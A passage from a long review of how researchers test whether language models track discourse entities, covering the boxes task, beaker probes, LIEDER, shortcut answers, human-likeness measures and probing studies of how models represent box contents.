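Σ P(correct form | context) / Σ [P(correct form | context) + P(wrong form | context)]

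where the sums run over all verbs. Here that is 0.70 / 1.00, or 70%. The equal count measures systematicity, and the last score measures what the model is likely to write.

When real models were tested on over a thousand verbs, the three scores differed in the same way. For GPT-2 XL, on verbs inside an embedded clause, the usual test gave 0.89, the equal count 0.65, and the weighted score 0.96. The weighted score is a probability, not a count of right answers, so it is only loosely comparable with the other two. The hand-picked verbs in the usual test overstated how systematic the model was and slightly understated how reliably it writes.

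Each comparison in Experiment 2 of the 2022 suite has only one right and one wrong continuation, so the same error is possible. Schuster and Linzen raised this problem themselves, which is why they also sampled text from the two largest models. Because both models often referred to things the context had not introduced, odd test sentences cannot fully explain their low scores. Schuster and Linzen did not run this check on the three smaller models.

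### The boxes task and the short stories

The boxes task shows what can happen when researchers judge an ability by one demanding test. In their experiments without fine-tuning, Kim and Schuster compared the models' answers with a strong guessing baseline that names up to three random objects from the clauses that mention the box. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat this baseline on boxes whose contents had changed, and it was right more than a quarter of the time even after seven operations on the same box. GPT-3, despite its size, and two Flan-T5 models mostly repeated the opening description.

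Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on a lot of computer code. Kim and Schuster compared six versions of these models and found that those trained on code were better at tracking entities, including one that had received no human feedback. They concluded that pretraining on text alone does not bring out this ability. They speculated that code helps because a program works only if its author keeps track of the variables.

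Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this idea in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* by comparing open models with versions their developers had trained further on code. This training clearly helped Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and DeepSeek at 7 billion, but made little difference to the smallest Llama 2 or to Gemma. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama with instruction tuning, was right about 64.9% of the boxes whose contents had changed.

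Small models often strayed from the required answer format, so the researchers forced the output into the right form, which removed one task demand. The boxes that no operation had touched provide a check for other demands. An early Llama model with 7 billion parameters got 97.9% of those boxes right but only 4.3% of the rest. It could evidently handle the question and the format, so its trouble must have come from the operations.

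But the boxes task is also hard for people. Kim and Schuster acknowledged that few if any people could do it from memory. Both could do it with the text in front of them, but they did not test anyone else. They argued that letting people see the text makes the comparison fair because a model can look back at every word of its input.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested people and models on the same short stories. For example, someone tidying a room puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is where the key is now. The stories have five levels of complexity, from one object in one place to four objects in four places. A computer generated them by filling names, objects and places into templates, so none could have appeared word for word in the training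 data.

The 48 participants read stories from the first four levels, with 40 seconds to read each one and 15 seconds to answer. In the explicit test, people and models had to supply the location. In the implicit test, people chose between two continuations, one of which described taking the object from the wrong place. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities given to such continuations. The researchers excluded participants from the results of any test on which they scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit test and 43 for the implicit one.

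| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | not analyzed | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | not analyzed | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, base | at or below chance | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, 70–72 billion | near ceiling | near ceiling |

Pythia reached the human level on the implicit test at 410 million parameters. As the stories became more complex, people's scores on the explicit test fell from 87.2% to 65.0%. Smaller models also declined, but the two largest did not.

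The two OLMo rows show how task demands affect a single model's score. The base version tracked the objects well when the researchers measured its probabilities but failed when it had to answer a question. Instruction tuning improved its answers but lowered its score from probabilities, which fits the grammar results in *FreqBLiMP*.

Models might also have chosen answers from word associations, since keys often go in boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard", or with improbable ones such as a volcano. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities, but their accuracy stayed within 3 points of their accuracy on the original stories.

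Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that earlier studies may have found large models and extra code necessary because of the demands of the boxes task. But the two tests arguably measure different things. In the stories, a model has to locate one object, usually after one or two moves, while in the boxes task it has to name everything in a box after as many as twelve operations. A small model could follow a key from a basket to a box and still lose track of the contents of seven boxes, so both results can be true. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) still describes pretrained models' ability on the boxes task as real but limited, and improved by code. The story results do not settle whether code is necessary, because the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some.

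There are also reasons to be careful with "human-level". The participants read under time pressure and apparently answered from memory, while the models had the whole text. In some of the printed examples of the implicit test, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentions, so a model could get these right by preferring any place already named. Making a test less demanding can therefore also make it easier to pass without being able to track entities. Even so, GPT-3's failure on the boxes now supports only a narrower claim about long lists of changes, not the general claim that models trained mainly on text cannot track entities.

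### The cost of claiming too little

Researchers who warn about high scores usually worry about hype. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that understating what current systems can do is also common and harmful.

One of Bowman's main examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which added distracting sentences to a reading test and found that the best systems scored much lower. The best of them fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the harder test, but papers, including one by Linzen in 2020, kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also checked ten conference papers from 2021 that analyzed pretrained models, and none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019.

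Bowman also objected to test sets whose writers keep only the questions that a particular model gets wrong. This selection makes the set hard, so a low score on it doesn't show how much of a language the model can handle. Because people sometimes disagree about the right answer, writers could even build a set on which a careful person would score 0%.

Bowman argues on practical grounds that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to listen to people who say it understands nothing, even when they also warn, correctly, that it treats some groups unfairly. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

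Bowman's argument against careless citation is strong, and it applies to the 2022 results for GPT-2 and GPT-3. It doesn't show that low scores are uninformative, and Bowman did not claim that it does. If a model's defenders could blame the test for every failure, no result would count against the model, so an excuse should come with a check. If the answer format is to blame, the model should also fail easy items in the same format. If the question is to blame, the model should do better when researchers read its probabilities. The format doesn't explain the failures of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which handled it perfectly well when nothing had moved. OLMo 2 did do better when researchers read its probabilities, which supports blaming the question.

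### What a low score rules out

GPT-3's poor results on the 2022 suite are not equally strong evidence. Its low strict score in Experiment 2 is good evidence that it did not handle the sentences as people do, because that experiment had a clear human standard and few task demands. Its chance-level score on "know" and "doubt" in Experiment 1 is much weaker evidence, because people's answers were inconsistent there.

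Schuster and Linzen's condition therefore holds in a more limited form. To handle a kind of sentence as people do, a model must score about as well as people on items of that kind. This assumes that people have judged the same items, that the model does well on easy items in the same format, and that the result does not depend on one wording or one way of measuring. Under those assumptions, a low score shows that this version of the model does not reliably handle those sentences as people do. It may still have the ability in a weaker form or on simpler texts, and a later model may have it.

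## Passing by shortcut, and passing a test that leaves things out

A low score can show that a model lacks an ability, provided the test meets the conditions above, but a high score doesn't show that the model has it. The model may have reached the right answers in some other way, or may have only the part of the ability that the test covers.

### Right answers without the ability

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. If the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct, a student can do well by always picking it. Schuster and Linzen designed Experiment 2 to prevent one shortcut, relying on the link between negation and an "it" that refers to nothing.

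Kim and Schuster found a larger problem in the 2021 experiments in which Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe to read the contents of beakers from a model's internal states. Each text in the main experiment describes seven beakers of colored liquid and then gives instructions. In a shortened example, the first beaker has one unit of green liquid, the second has two units of red and the third has three units of red. After the instructions to pour the last red beaker into the first and mix, the first holds four units of brown liquid, the second is unchanged and the third is empty. The probe predicted each beaker's state after each instruction and got 75–76% of the states right.

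Li shared the outputs, and Kim and Schuster sorted the cases by what had happened to the beaker. Each instruction involves at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers stay as they were. In 62.7% of cases the right answer was the same as in the opening description, so a rule that always repeats that description would score 62.7%, as Li, Nye and Andreas had noted. In another 24.9%, a beaker that had held liquid at the start was now empty. Many of these answers can be worked out from an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" alone. Only the remaining 12.4% of cases tested whether the probe could combine the opening description with the instructions.

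| Cases | Share of all cases | Probe's accuracy | Right answers if there were 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% | 760 of 876 |
| All others | 12.4% | 3.1% | 4 of 124 |
| Together | 100% | 76.4% | 764 of 1,000 |

The overall score is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by their shares:

0.876 × 86.8% + 0.124 × 3.1% ≈ 76.4%

The probe scored 76.4%, and it would still have scored 76.0% if it had got every hard case wrong. A probe that got every hard case and 73% of the easy ones right would also have scored 76.4%. A rule that repeated the opening description and recognized emptied beakers would have scored 87.6% without ever working out a mixture.

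Kim and Schuster concluded that the 2021 results left open whether the language models could track anything. The probe may have failed the hard cases because the beaker task also requires some arithmetic and the knowledge that red and green liquid make brown.

Kim and Schuster found similar weaknesses in two other experiments by Li, Nye and Andreas. One used descriptions from a text-based game. The probe classified statements about the state of the game after the player's actions, such as that a wooden door is closed, as true or false with 96.9% accuracy. But many of the statements were true in every game (the chest drawer was always in the bedroom), and a baseline that ignored the story and gave the most common answer from the training data scored 88.5%. The probe made only about a quarter as many errors as this baseline, so it must have used other information, which could have been the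 player's actions or a subtler regularity in the games.

In the other experiment, the researchers edited a model's internal states. They ran the model on a text in which someone drains a beaker, took the states for that beaker's description, and inserted them into the states for a text with a different instruction. The model's prediction of the next instruction then fitted both events more often than before. This suggested that the model updates the states for a beaker's description as the beaker's contents change. However, the inserted beaker was always empty, so the result may show only that the word "drain" affects those states. Kim and Schuster pointed out that the experiment would need instructions that don't reveal the beaker's final contents.

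The boxes task avoids such giveaways because it has no operation that simply empties a box. Kim and Schuster also reported accuracy by the number of operations on each box, so untouched boxes could not inflate an average.

A model can still take a shortcut in the basic boxes task because each operation names the objects it moves. The model can list the objects mentioned with a box and cross out those that were moved out, without working out the contents after each step. In a harder version, an instruction such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 5" names no objects, so the model has to know what was in Box 2 at that point. GPT-3.5 also beat the random baseline on this version, but its lead shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

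*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* analyzes three open models, mainly a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, and finds that they do something close to this collecting and crossing out. When an instruction removes an object, the model attaches a kind of mark that makes the object's name less likely everywhere, not just for the box it came from. This gives the right answer as long as the object plays no further part in the text. It should fail if, for example, someone takes an apple out of Box 1 while another apple is in Box 2.

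The researchers used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, and the models failed in those ways. Existing tests had missed these failures because they contained no texts that would expose them. Disabling the mark fixed part of the problem.

### What a suite leaves out

Even a test without shortcuts would cover only part of an ability, and a broad test can hide the gaps. Before 2022, researchers commonly tested whether a model recognizes coherent text by shuffling the sentences of a story and comparing the two versions. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) ran this test on the smallest GPT-2 with 1,871 five-sentence stories. The model gave the shuffled version a higher average surprisal 86% of the time. When they shuffled only the context and measured the surprisal of the unchanged last sentence, the score fell to 50%, which is chance. It fell partly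 because some last sentences also made sense after the shuffled context.

Beyer and colleagues also tested a narrower skill, the choice between a pronoun and a repeated phrase. After a sentence that mentions a man at the top of a ladder, people would normally continue with "you can't see him yet" rather than clumsily repeat "the man at the top of the ladder". GPT-2 had no clear preference for the pronoun, scoring between 42% and 56% depending on the kind of text. The comparison may be unfair to models, because words that have just occurred are easy to predict, which lowers the average surprisal of the repeated phrase. Still, the 86% score on shuffled stories did not indicate this lack of preference.

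In Experiment 2 of the 2022 suite, the two nouns in each context are always different, such as "dog" and "cat", so a model could pass by keeping one record for each noun that a sentence introduces. Karttunen's imaginary machine keeps one record for each individual. The two methods give different results only when a text mentions two things of the same kind.

Zhu and Frank included this case in LIEDER. They divided the knowledge behind discourse entities into four requirements from earlier work in semantics.

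| Requirement | Meaning | How a text or reader could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The dog" needs a dog that the text has introduced. | Using "the dog" when neither John nor Mark owns one |
| Uniqueness | "The dog" needs exactly one such dog. | Using "the dog" when John and Mark own one each |
| Plurality | "The dogs" needs more than one. | Using "the dogs" when only John owns one |
| Novelty | Each use of "a dog" introduces a new dog. | Taking John's dog and Mark's dog to be the same animal |

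John and Mark each either own a dog or don't, which gives four contexts. The continuation is "The dog is very cute" or "The dogs are very cute". Three of the eight combinations are acceptable, because the singular fits the two contexts where exactly one man owns a dog and the plural fits the one where both do. Zhu and Frank compared each acceptable combination with each of the five others, which gives 15 comparisons, and ran them all on 16 items with different nouns and verbs. They tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and OpenAI's babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also had 80 people rate the combinations on a scale from 1 to 7, and excluded four who did badly on control questions.

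Models and people were at or near ceiling on existence. The models also did well on plurality, and nearly always gave "The dogs are very cute" its highest probability when both men owned a dog. They had trouble with the singular "The dog is very cute", which should be less probable when both men own a dog than when only John does. People's ratings went in this direction on 75% of items, but Llama 3 70B was the only model that did better than chance. The models did better when Mark was the only owner, which fits their preference for recent entities.

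The models may have failed because they have not learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or because they do not count John's dog and Mark's dog as two. Zhu and Frank think the problem is the counting, which makes this a failure of novelty. One of their reasons is that the models nearly always preferred "the dog" to "the dogs" when only one man owned a dog. That is weak evidence, because a model that had learned only the rule for "the dogs" would do the same.

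A second experiment gives better evidence that the models know "the dog" requires a single dog. Zhu and Frank changed the second clause to "Mark owns a different dog", and the models' accuracy rose significantly (p < 0.001). If the models didn't know the rule, making it clear that there were two dogs should not have helped. Zhu and Frank suspect that models tie each entity to a distinct noun, which would work for a cat and a dog, and so for the whole 2022 suite, but not for two dogs.

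### Every, either and double negatives

LIEDER uses only simple clauses, in which negation, "failed" or "doubt" decides whether there is an entity. Other words, such as "every", limit how far a text can refer back to an entity. "He dreamed of the harvest" is fine after "A farmer worked in the field", but odd after "Every farmer worked in the field", because there is no particular farmer for "he" to refer to. Zhu, Frank and colleagues tested six models on such sentences in 2025. The open models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest models could do.

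They recruited 104 people to choose the more acceptable of two texts in each trial, and 85 passed the attention checks. Each person saw 22 test items and 44 fillers.

For "every", Zhu and colleagues thought that a direct comparison of two contexts would be too lenient. The pronoun is fine if it stays in the same sentence, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". They therefore measured how much probability the model takes away when the pronoun moves to a new sentence. A model passes an item if

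P(every, one sentence) − P(every, two sentences) > P(a, one sentence) − P(a, two sentences).

This measure uses differences between raw probabilities, which grow with the probabilities themselves. A model could therefore pass without any special treatment of "every" if the context made both versions ten times as likely.

For sentences with "or", neither the context nor the continuation stays the same, so Zhu and colleagues scored whole sentences. They took each sentence's log probability, subtracted the log frequencies of its words, and divided the result by the sentence's length. The table gives the main results for all three groups of sentences.

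| Better, according to theory | Worse, according to theory | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed ... | Every farmer worked in the field. He dreamed ... | All above chance, Llama models about 75% | At ceiling |
| John owns a donkey, and he beats it. It is a big one. | If (or whenever) John owns a donkey, he beats it. It is a big one. | At ceiling | Above chance, but lower than the models |
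| The same, followed by "He also feeds it" | The same, followed by "He also feeds it" | Preferred the better text | Preferred the worse text |
| The farmer owned a cow. It was away ... | The farmer didn't own a cow. It was away ... | All succeeded | High |
| It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow. It was away ... | The farmer didn't own a cow. It was away ... | Three of six had trouble | Above chance |
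| Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden ... | There was no manuscript, and it was hidden ... | At ceiling | Preferred the better text |
| There was no manuscript, or it was hidden ... | There was no manuscript, and it was hidden ... | Around chance | Better than the models |
| There was no manuscript, or it was hidden ... | Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden ... | Preferred the worse text | No clear preference |

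The models followed the theory on "He also feeds it", but people did not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people read the remark as still falling under "if" or "whenever", or that they prefer to continue with the subject of the previous sentence. A model that matched people would have lost points on these items.

"It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that the farmer did own one, so a later sentence can refer to the cow. Contrary to the theory's prediction, two of the Llama models preferred the plain negation to the double negative as the context. Double negatives are rare and awkward, so Zhu and colleagues tried to make them easier by starting the continuation with "in fact". This helped most of the models with the double negatives, but it also made all six prefer "The farmer didn't own a cow" to "The farmer owned a cow" as the context, while people's choices hardly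 changed.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models rely on particular words where people respond to sentence structure. The results for "either" fit this explanation. Adding "either" to a sentence with "or" doesn't change whether "it" can refer to the manuscript, yet the models always favored the sentence with "either", even when it was the worse one. The better sentence lacked "either" in two comparisons, but people had no preference in one of them, so only the other is a clear failure by a human standard.

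The evidence from "in fact" is less convincing. The probability of the continuation apparently includes the words "in fact", which writers often use after denying something. The reversal could therefore reflect the probability of that phrase rather than a change in how the models treat "it". Schuster and Linzen had a similar problem with the neutral control in Experiment 1.

Even together, these suites cover a small part of what readers do with entities. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also tests whether models can tell which entities matter most in a document and how its statements relate to one another. It includes bridging inference, in which a reader connects something new to something already mentioned, as when a text introduces a house and then refers to "the kitchen".

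Drożdż and Heilbron used short stories that involve only moving objects from place to place, so they do not claim that a model with a superhuman score on the stories understands discourse as well as people do. They cite work in which much larger models did worse than people at finding plot holes.

### Why a pass doesn't prove the ability

Both problems make the same argument invalid:

1. If a model tracks entities as people do, it gets a high score.
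2. This model gets a high score.
3. Therefore, this model tracks entities as people do.

Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed the street. If any model with the ability would score high, then a low score does show that the ability is missing, so a high score can be necessary for having the ability without being sufficient to prove it.

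Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found the same mistake in research that uses neural networks as models of the brain. They argue that many papers in this field assume that if a network's results correlate with human behavior or brain data, the network does what people do. In their view, the rule should run the other way: if a network does what people do, its results will correlate with the human data. Their example is two mantelpiece clocks that look alike and show the same time, although one contains clockwork and the other a chip.

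They also point out that researchers treat successes and failures differently. When a network matches human data, researchers count this as evidence that it works like a person. But when changes to an image that are too small for people to see make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, researchers usually suggest improving the network and seldom conclude that it doesn't work like a person. The same could happen with discourse entities if people treated a pass as proof and blamed every failure on the test.

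A critic could reply that this argument applies to every test, because any test has a finite number of items and some rule other than the ability will always fit them all. Scientists also routinely support theories by confirming their predictions, which has the same logical form. If affirming the consequent were enough reason to dismiss a high score on the 2022 suite, it would also be enough to dismiss a high score on LIEDER, on any better suite, and on every exam that people take.

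Guest and Martin accept part of this. They do not recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems, in which evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. They also accept that claiming a network "may" work like the brain avoids the fallacy if readers take the claim as a statement about probability. But they insist that the rule must still go from the ability to the data.

No suite can prove that a model has the ability, as the critic says, but suites differ in how many rival explanations they rule out. The table lists some rules a model could follow, with a test on which each rule would do well and one on which it would fail.

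| Rule | Does well on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the opening description | Beakers that nobody touched | Boxes whose contents have changed |
| Follow negation with an "it" that refers to nothing | Experiment 1 of the 2022 suite | Experiment 2 |
| Keep one record per noun | All of the 2022 suite | LIEDER items with two dogs |
| Favor sentences with "either" | "Either ... or" against "and" | Comparisons in which the worse sentence has "either" |

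High scores on both the 2022 suite and LIEDER are therefore better evidence than a high score on the 2022 suite alone, because they also rule out a model that keeps one record per noun. A thousand more items like those in Experiment 1 would make a lucky pass less likely, but they wouldn't rule out a model that passes by linking negation with an empty "it".

Researchers can design a suite to exclude a rule only after someone has thought of it. They can sometimes find one by looking inside the model, as they did with the mark on removed objects, and then write items on which the rule fails. High scores alone leave some doubt about their cause. Kim and Schuster acknowledged that some other capacity, such as combining the parts of a sentence into its meaning, might explain the differences between their models.

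A model could also combine several shortcuts, one for each suite. As the items become more varied, the combined shortcuts have to handle more cases. If the model gave the right answer for every operator, every order and any number of dogs, it would be hard to tell from its answers what it lacked.

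## What "human-like" adds to getting the answers right

Schuster and Linzen's warning was about human-like ability, and "human-like" can mean at least four things. A model may give the same answers as people, make the same errors, have difficulty in the same places, or work in the same way. The table gives a discourse example of each and the evidence needed to show it.

| Sense | Discourse example | Evidence needed |
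|---|---|---|
| Same answers | After "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", people and the model both prefer a remark about the dog. | Accuracy on items that people have also judged |
| Same errors | Some readers of a story think a key is still in the basket it has left, and the model makes this mistake in the same stories. | Wrong answers, compared item by item |
| Same difficulty | People slow down at a phrase that refers to something mentioned long before, and the model's surprisal rises there. | Reading times and surprisal |
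| Same way of working | People update a mental picture of a room as they read, and so does the model. | Experiments on the model's internal states |

A suite scored by accuracy can show only whether a model gives the same answers as people. Even scored differently, the 2022 suite would provide little evidence about the other senses of "human-like". People made almost no errors in Experiment 2, so there is almost nothing to compare a model's errors with, and Schuster and Linzen reported people's choices, not their reading times.

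### The same errors

Suppose a person and a model each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. If they fail the same 20 questions, their results match on all 100. If they never fail the same question, their results match on only 60. If their errors are unrelated, both succeed on about 64 questions and both fail on about 4, so their results match on 68. Accuracy is 80% in all three cases. Robert Geirhos and colleagues used a measure that separates them in a 2020 study of image recognition:

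κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement, here 0.68, is how often the person and the model would agree if their errors were unrelated. The measure is 1 if they fail the same questions, 0 if their errors are unrelated, and −0.25 if they never fail the same question.

Drożdż and Heilbron cite that study when they acknowledge that they compared people and models by error rates alone. Their implicit test allowed only one kind of error, and the answers in their explicit test were hard to sort into comparable kinds. Their results therefore don't show whether a person and a model that both scored 75% made mistakes on the same stories.

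Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *CogBattery* (2026) compares 54 open models with published human data on 13 psychology tasks. In one of these, the n-back task, people watch a series of items and respond when the current item matches the one a fixed number of places back. People tend to respond wrongly to "lures", which match an item in a nearby but wrong position. The models did too, which looks human-like. But they also responded wrongly to many items that weren't lures, and their false-alarm rate on those items was 0.257 higher than people's. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

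*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), by contrast, reports that people and language models make similar errors on the same everyday reasoning questions, including pairs that differ by one word. People's errors were broadly consistent when they saw the questions again, so guessing and inattention can't fully explain them. Whether models share people's errors evidently depends on the task, and neither study tested discourse entities.

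### Difficulty in the same places

Readers can understand a text correctly and still find parts of it hard, and psychologists detect this difficulty mainly from reading times. Surprisal is the model's counterpart of reading time, so researchers can check whether it rises where people slow down.

*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) did this with materials from classic reading experiments. An anaphor is an expression that refers to the same thing as an earlier expression, its antecedent. In one text, a mechanic kicks "the metal chair", drives home to fetch a tool, and later feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". Readers spend longer on "the metal furniture" if the drive took two hours than if it took ten minutes, although the number of words is the same.

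The researchers tested six factors of this kind on five open models: GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 12B, and two Mistral models with 7 and 24 billion parameters. The table shows which models' surprisal changed in the same direction as people's reading times.

| Factor | Readers are slower when | Models that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | the title does not focus on the antecedent | all five |
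| Distance in the text | more sentences separate the two expressions | all five |
| Distance in the story | the story has moved farther from the antecedent | all except Pythia |
| Time in the story | more time has passed | Llama and Mistral 7B |
| Typicality | the antecedent is an unusual member of its category, such as a stool instead of a chair | GPT-2 XL |
| Interference | the text mentions a typical rival, such as a desk instead of a shelf | GPT-2 XL |

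Three experiments each combined two factors, giving four versions of every text. The researchers predicted the lowest surprisal for the version with both factors favorable, the highest for the one with neither, and intermediate values for the other two. Four models showed this complete order for topic and distance in the text, two showed it for distance and time in the story, and none showed it for typicality and interference.

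Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had only 16 texts in the first experiment and 19 in each of the others. Of the 24 possible orders of four versions, 2 fit the prediction, so a model whose surprisal had nothing to do with the factors would fit about one time in twelve. With five such models, the chance that at least one fits is about 35%, if their results are independent. Four fits out of five would therefore be unlikely by chance, but a single model's success is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled each text's four surprisals to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large the differences were. A model could show the human order with differences far too small to matter.

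Zhang and colleagues suggest that a preference for recent words may imitate the distance effects. That fits the results on LIEDER, where models did better with the entity mentioned last. It less obviously explains the effect of distance within the story, because about 15 sentences separated the anaphor from its antecedent in those texts whether the story had moved far or not. In their view, interference requires similar memories to compete when a reader searches for the right one, and language models have no component built to do this.

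The models also answered a question about each text, such as which piece of metal furniture the mechanic had kicked. In the first experiment, Llama 8B and Mistral 24B got nearly all the answers right in every version, so their accuracy barely fell in the versions where people's does. Only GPT-2 XL, the oldest and smallest model, showed the complete human pattern in that experiment.

### Being misled as people are

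A second study shows that a model may have to make a mistake to count as human-like. "The waitress who sat near the girls were unhappy" is ungrammatical, but people read "were" faster after "girls" than after "girl", as if they had briefly mistaken the plural noun for the subject. Linguists call this agreement attraction.

Commas can change the effect. In "The waitress, who sat near the girls, were unhappy", the clause about the girls is appositive, meaning it adds a side remark and doesn't help to identify the waitress. In a 2024 reading experiment, Sanghee Kim and Ming Xiang found no attraction in such sentences. They did find it, with or without commas, in sentences like "The musicians, who the reviewer praise highly, will win a Grammy", where the misleading noun, "musicians", is the topic of the discourse when the reader reaches "praise". Readers evidently use a noun's role in the discourse,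 not just the punctuation.

Sanghee Kim and Forrest Davis (2025), in *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects*, turned these findings into tests for 25 language models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters. For the waitress sentences, they calculated

Δ = S(were | ... girls ...) − S(were | ... girl ...)

where S is surprisal. Attraction makes Δ negative. The table gives the three tests, with the number of models that passed each.

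| What a human-like model should show | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Waitress sentences: attraction without commas, and significantly less with them | 8 of 25 |
| Musician sentences: attraction with and without commas | 22 of 25 |
| Grammatical sentences ("the waitress ... was"): no attraction | 0 of 25 |

Seventeen models failed the waitress test, mostly because the commas made too little difference. Three others, all trained on dialogue, failed the musician test because the commas removed the attraction there too. Five models passed both. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, failed a stricter version of the musician test, which required the attraction to be about as strong with commas as without. The four that also passed this version were GPT-2 small, two GPT-Neo models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and a dialogue model with 345 million parameters. None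 of the six instruction-tuned models passed the waitress test.

Kim and Davis conclude that the models closest to people were mostly small ones and ones trained on dialogue. The evidence for dialogue training is weak, because only one of the four best models had it. Size doesn't consistently explain the results either, since GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters failed while the smaller and larger versions passed. Large size was clearly not enough, since only one of the 12 models labeled "large" passed the waitress test.

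All 25 models failed the test on grammatical sentences because a misleading noun affected their surprisal even when the verb was correct. Some psychologists argue that the human result for grammatical sentences partly reflects how participants in earlier experiments answered questions. Kim and Xiang designed their experiments to avoid this problem, but any test of human-likeness still depends on the human finding being correct.

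A perfect judge of grammar would never mistake "girls" for the subject, so it would fail both attraction tests but get full marks on a suite scored by accuracy.

### Models that find reading too easy

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen (who also co-authored the 2022 suite) argue that this conflict between accuracy and human-likeness has grown as models have improved. In earlier studies, models that predicted the next word better also predicted human reading times better. Since around 2022 the relation has reversed, because most words are much more predictable to the strongest models than to people.

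Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch between models' surprisal and human reading times to models' better long-term and short-term memory. An English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models forget less of what they have seen. Models also remember the text in front of them almost perfectly. In a long Russian novel with a large cast, a model can easily predict the return of a character whom a reader has forgotten. When researchers limited a model's access to earlier words, its surprisal usually matched reading times better, which supports the short-term memory explanation.

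The same memory may explain why models have only mild difficulty with sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. Oh and Linzen also cite evidence that models make fewer agreement attraction errors than people. This is compatible with the 25 failures on grammatical sentences, because Kim and Davis tested where attraction occurred, while Oh and Linzen were discussing how much of it there was. A model can make fewer of these errors than people overall and still make some where people don't.

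### How models work on the boxes task

Reading times and errors are only indirect evidence of how an answer came about. Psychologists often describe readers as building a situation model, an internal picture of what a text describes, and updating it as they read. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues, examines whether language models do the same on the boxes task. Two of the colleagues, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster, created the task.

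The researchers gave models texts ending in a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the" and examined the models' internal states at the final "the". For each of the 100 objects used in the texts, they trained three kinds of probes, the small classifiers described earlier. A global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, or that none did. A local probe predicted whether the object was in the box named in that final phrase. A third probe predicted whether the text had mentioned the object at all.

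If the model kept track of the full state of the boxes, the global probe should have been able to read it. In a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, the global probe's accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%), while the local probe reached nearly 90% (chance is 50%). The probe for mentions also did well, so the model had recorded which objects were mentioned but had not sorted them by box. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the same overall result.

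The model could still have updated each box's contents as it read and stored the result elsewhere in the text. To test this, the researchers trained probes on the box number in each sentence that changed a box's contents. Those probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they reported were really there. For probes on the final "the", the figures were 63% and 57%.

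The model might also have worked through the changes one by one at the end of the text. A language model processes each word in a series of layers, so the box's earlier contents should then have been readable in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. The researchers found no such sequence and concluded that the model collects everything relevant to the box in parallel, once the question shows which box matters.

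A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information could be present in a form a simple classifier can't detect. Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the model's internal states. In their texts, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy, and an instruction swaps the contents of R and S. They copied internal states from the model's processing of one text into its processing of a slightly different one and recorded which copies changed the answer.

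Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned the sock. If the model had updated its record of the boxes at the swap, that information should have come by way of Box R. The model apparently kept the original arrangement, redirected the question about R to S at the end, and looked up the object there. This held for four models from the Gemma and Llama families. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Oh and Demberg recovered most of the behavior with 38 of the model's 672 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. These heads alone gave 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for 38 heads chosen at random.

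### Removal everywhere at once

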